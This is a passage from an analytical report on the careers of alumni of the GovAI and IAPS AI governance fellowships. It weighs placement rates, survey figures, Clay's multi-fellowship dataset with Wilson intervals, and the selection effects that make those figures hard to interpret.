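At GovAI, Bernardi's paper on adapting to advanced AI set out ways to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses of the technology, such as election interference and cyberterrorism. Calvin Duff studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. Past applied projects include a series of policy memos and a training programme for policymakers.

Some of this work takes longer than three months. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) and *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) both mention that some fellows moved into entirely new subjects while others extended work they had already started. A polished paper at the end of the term may therefore owe a lot to work done before the fellowship.

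More than half of the last IAPS cohort took extensions, which lengthen the project work from ten weeks to between 14 and 22. Averaged over the whole cohort, including those who left on time, that is more than two extra weeks each. An IAPS fellow's output therefore often reflects more than three months of work. GovAI does not mention extensions in its winter 2027 call, though its fellows may well finish papers in their own time after they leave.

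Neither organisation has published a count of outputs per fellow. IAPS (2025) reported that it published eight major reports in 2025 but did not say how many of them involved fellows. GovAI lists its publications for the same year without marking which authors were Seasonal Fellows. A count of publications would also miss much of the work, such as Zoumpalova's consultation or a confidential memo to a minister.

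### Where the first IAPS cohort went

IAPS described the next steps of all twelve 2024 fellows within months of the end of the programme.

| Fellow | Next step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Rida Fayyaz | Senior technical programme manager in responsible AI at Microsoft | New job |
| Vinay Hiremath | Position at GovAI in London, on international policy and standards | New job |
| Amin Oueslati | Associate at The Future Society, Berlin | New job |
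| Jonathan Schmidt | Analyst at The Future Society, Brussels | New job |
| Tereza Zoumpalova | Associate at The Future Society, Paris | New job |
| Tao Burga | Work at New York University and a non-resident fellowship at the Institute for Progress | New job |
| Romeo Dean | AI Futures Project, after finishing his master's degree | New job, not yet started |
| Christian Chung | Doctorate at Princeton, with a fellowship at RAND | Continued study |
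| Christopher Covino | CISA, with a part-time advisory role at IAPS | Continued work |
| Sumaya Nur Adan | Research affiliation at Oxford, with further work for IAPS | Continued work |
| Ulysse Richard | UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and his master's thesis | Continued work and study |
| Jamie Bernardi | Planned to look for a role in UK AI policy | No job yet |

Seven of the twelve had started a new job or had one lined up. Four were continuing earlier work or study, sometimes with a new role as well, and Bernardi was still looking.

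Three of the seven new jobs were at The Future Society, where those three fellows had done their projects. Oueslati, for instance, led The Future Society's contribution to two working groups on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, then joined its staff to continue in the same groups. Each of the three had three months to show The Future Society how they worked before it hired them, an advantage that fellows in an office-based programme can have too.

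The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a placement. The narrower count is seven of twelve fellows, or 58%. It excludes Richard, whose existing UN job already dealt with military uses of AI, and Chung, whose doctorate is about AI and military strategy. Counting everyone who works on or studies AI governance, broadly understood, raises the figure to eleven, or 92%. Bernardi is the only exception, though he had already co-founded an AI safety education charity and held two fellowships.

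The list also shows only what fellows were doing at one point in time. IAPS has since reported that Adan co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. IAPS has not published a similar list for any full later cohort, only selected examples. One is Dave Banerjee, now a researcher at IAPS, who wrote a report during his fellowship on protecting AI systems from tampering.

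### What GovAI reports about its alumni

GovAI, which has many more alumni than IAPS, wrote in its 2025 annual report that about 60% of its alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field.

GovAI's 60% figure uses a fairly strict measure. It apparently leaves out fellows who went on to a doctorate in AI policy or to technical safety research. It also allows a year to pass, so it should exclude many stopgap jobs. The 58% from IAPS's first cohort is not a close comparison, because it comes from twelve people, some only just hired, and no one has checked where they all were a year later.

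GovAI does not say how many alumni it traced, which cohorts they came from or how it handled those it could not find. In 2025 it built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which may be the source of the 60% figure. The report came out in early 2026, so alumni who had finished at least a year earlier did so before GovAI moved to London. The figure therefore describes the Oxford years and can't show whether the move has helped fellows find jobs.

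In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had accelerated their career by one year and increased their future impact by 50%. To answer, alumni had to imagine what they would have done without the fellowship, which is hard to do accurately, and those who enjoyed the programme may overestimate its effect. It is also unclear what a 50% increase in impact means for, say, a civil servant who drafts AI regulations.

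The survey's missing response rate is a problem here too. A similar survey by MATS, a research programme mainly for people entering technical AI safety, shows how much this matters. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports that 72 people replied, or 46% of alumni from the first four programmes, and that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment or control. That implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said they were in the field. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were in the field and 90% if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but readers cannot calculate a similar range for GovAI's survey.

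### A dataset that covers both programmes

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the only outside source found so far that includes both fellowships in one dataset. Clay manually reviewed 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes. He chose what he called late-stage fellowships, meaning those he thought could lead directly to a job, and found fellows through what they had posted on LinkedIn. He mainly wanted to know how many had done more than one fellowship.

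| | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Before this one | After this one | 95% interval for any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 24 (20.3%) | 15 | 12 | 14.1% to 28.5% |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 4 | 0 | 13.8% to 60.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 139 (21.5%) | 80 | 72 | 18.5% to 24.8% |

The last column is not in Clay's post. It gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how uncertain a percentage is when it comes from a small number of cases. If p is the observed share, n the number of profiles and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

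(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Four of 12 IAPS fellows did another fellowship, which gives a range from about 14% to 61%. GovAI's entire range falls within it. One more or one fewer such fellow would have moved the IAPS figure from 33% to 42% or 25%. The data are therefore compatible with IAPS fellows being much more likely than GovAI fellows to do another fellowship, or somewhat less likely.

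Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat the profiles as a random sample. Clay could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he warns that people are less likely to list less competitive fellowships. He also reports eleven IAPS profiles in his notes but twelve in his table.

Even with perfect data, it would be unclear whether it is good or bad for many fellows to do more than one fellowship. Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of alumni went on to another fellowship. A commenter replied that some people may need six months to change careers, which two fellowships would give them. All four IAPS fellows in the table had done their other fellowship first, so IAPS may have been their last step before a job.

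Clay also counted nine links between GovAI and IAPS, one of the highest totals for any pair of programmes. This can't be a count of people from the IAPS row, because only four people in that row had done any other fellowship, and Clay doesn't explain the difference. The links are good evidence that the programmes share people, which fits with what is known of individual fellows such as Bernardi, but they don't show how many.

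#### The 80% figure

Clay estimated that around 80% of alumni from all nine programmes were still working in AI safety. This figure isn't directly comparable with GovAI's 60%, which counts only longer-term roles in AI governance. Clay included technical safety work, and MATS alone supplied a third of his profiles. A GovAI alumna who now does technical safety research could therefore count towards Clay's 80% but not GovAI's 60%.

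GovAI looked at people a year after their fellowship, while Clay's profiles range from current participants to people who finished long ago. He produced his estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and described it as directional. He told a commenter that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety. His 80% figure can't be used to compare GovAI and IAPS because he did not publish separate retention figures for them.

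### Why the job figures do not show which format works better

Both programmes accept only about one applicant in 200. In 2025, GovAI received 18,000 applications and IAPS over 5,600. People who get in are likely to do well even without a fellowship. GovAI selects fellows using a reasoning test, a paid work test, an interview and reference checks, and a think tank might hire a researcher in much the same way. So the fact that 60% of GovAI's fellows found a longer-term job in the field doesn't show how much the fellowship helped. If half would have found one anyway, the fellowship raised the share by ten percentage points, but if only a tenth would have, it raised the share by fifty.

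Selection has also changed. GovAI had 670 applications in 2023 and 9,700 in 2024. The number of fellows equalled about 3.6% of that year's applicants in 2023 and less than 0.5% in each of the next two years. These rates are rough because people may apply in one year for a place in the next, and many of the extra applications may have been weak. But if London fellows have better careers than Oxford fellows did, the larger pool of applicants could be part of the reason.

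Researchers can partly deal with this problem by following people who nearly got in. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* describes a study of more than 2,000 applicants to four American public service fellowships. The Harvard research group compared fellows' careers over time with those of finalists who did not take part. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job in the year after the programme. The gap later shrank but remained eight years after the fellowships began.

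Finalists are a much better comparison group than the general public, though they may still differ from fellows in ways that interviewers noticed. Neither IAPS nor GovAI appears to have published what became of its finalists. The 30 points should not be applied to IAPS or GovAI, because the four American programmes set out to bring people into public service and the study did not compare remote with in-person fellowships.

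Another difficulty is that some fellows already work in the field when they arrive. IAPS's 2026 cohort included Ben Carroll, who works on national security policy at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jack He, who helped set up Australia's equivalent. If they are still in AI governance in a year, they would count as successes in a simple placement rate, even though the fellowship did not bring them into the field. It may have made them better at their jobs, but a placement rate does not measure that. A cohort with more undergraduates would have a lower placement rate, partly because many would go back to university.

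The job market also varies by city and year. A Washington fellow with the right to work in the United States can apply for jobs that a London fellow on a three-month visa cannot easily take. Of the three fellows who joined The Future Society in 2024, two had worked on the EU's Code of Practice during its drafting and the third on the upcoming Paris summit. They finished just as a European organisation needed people with that experience. A fellow with the same skills might have found it harder to get such a job a year earlier, whether the fellowship was remote or in person.

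The two groups of alumni overlap. Hiremath went from an IAPS fellowship to a position at GovAI, and Duff went from a GovAI fellowship to an IAPS fellowship. If Duff moves into an AI policy job next year, both organisations could fairly count him as a successful alumnus, and it would be very hard to tell how much either fellowship had helped.
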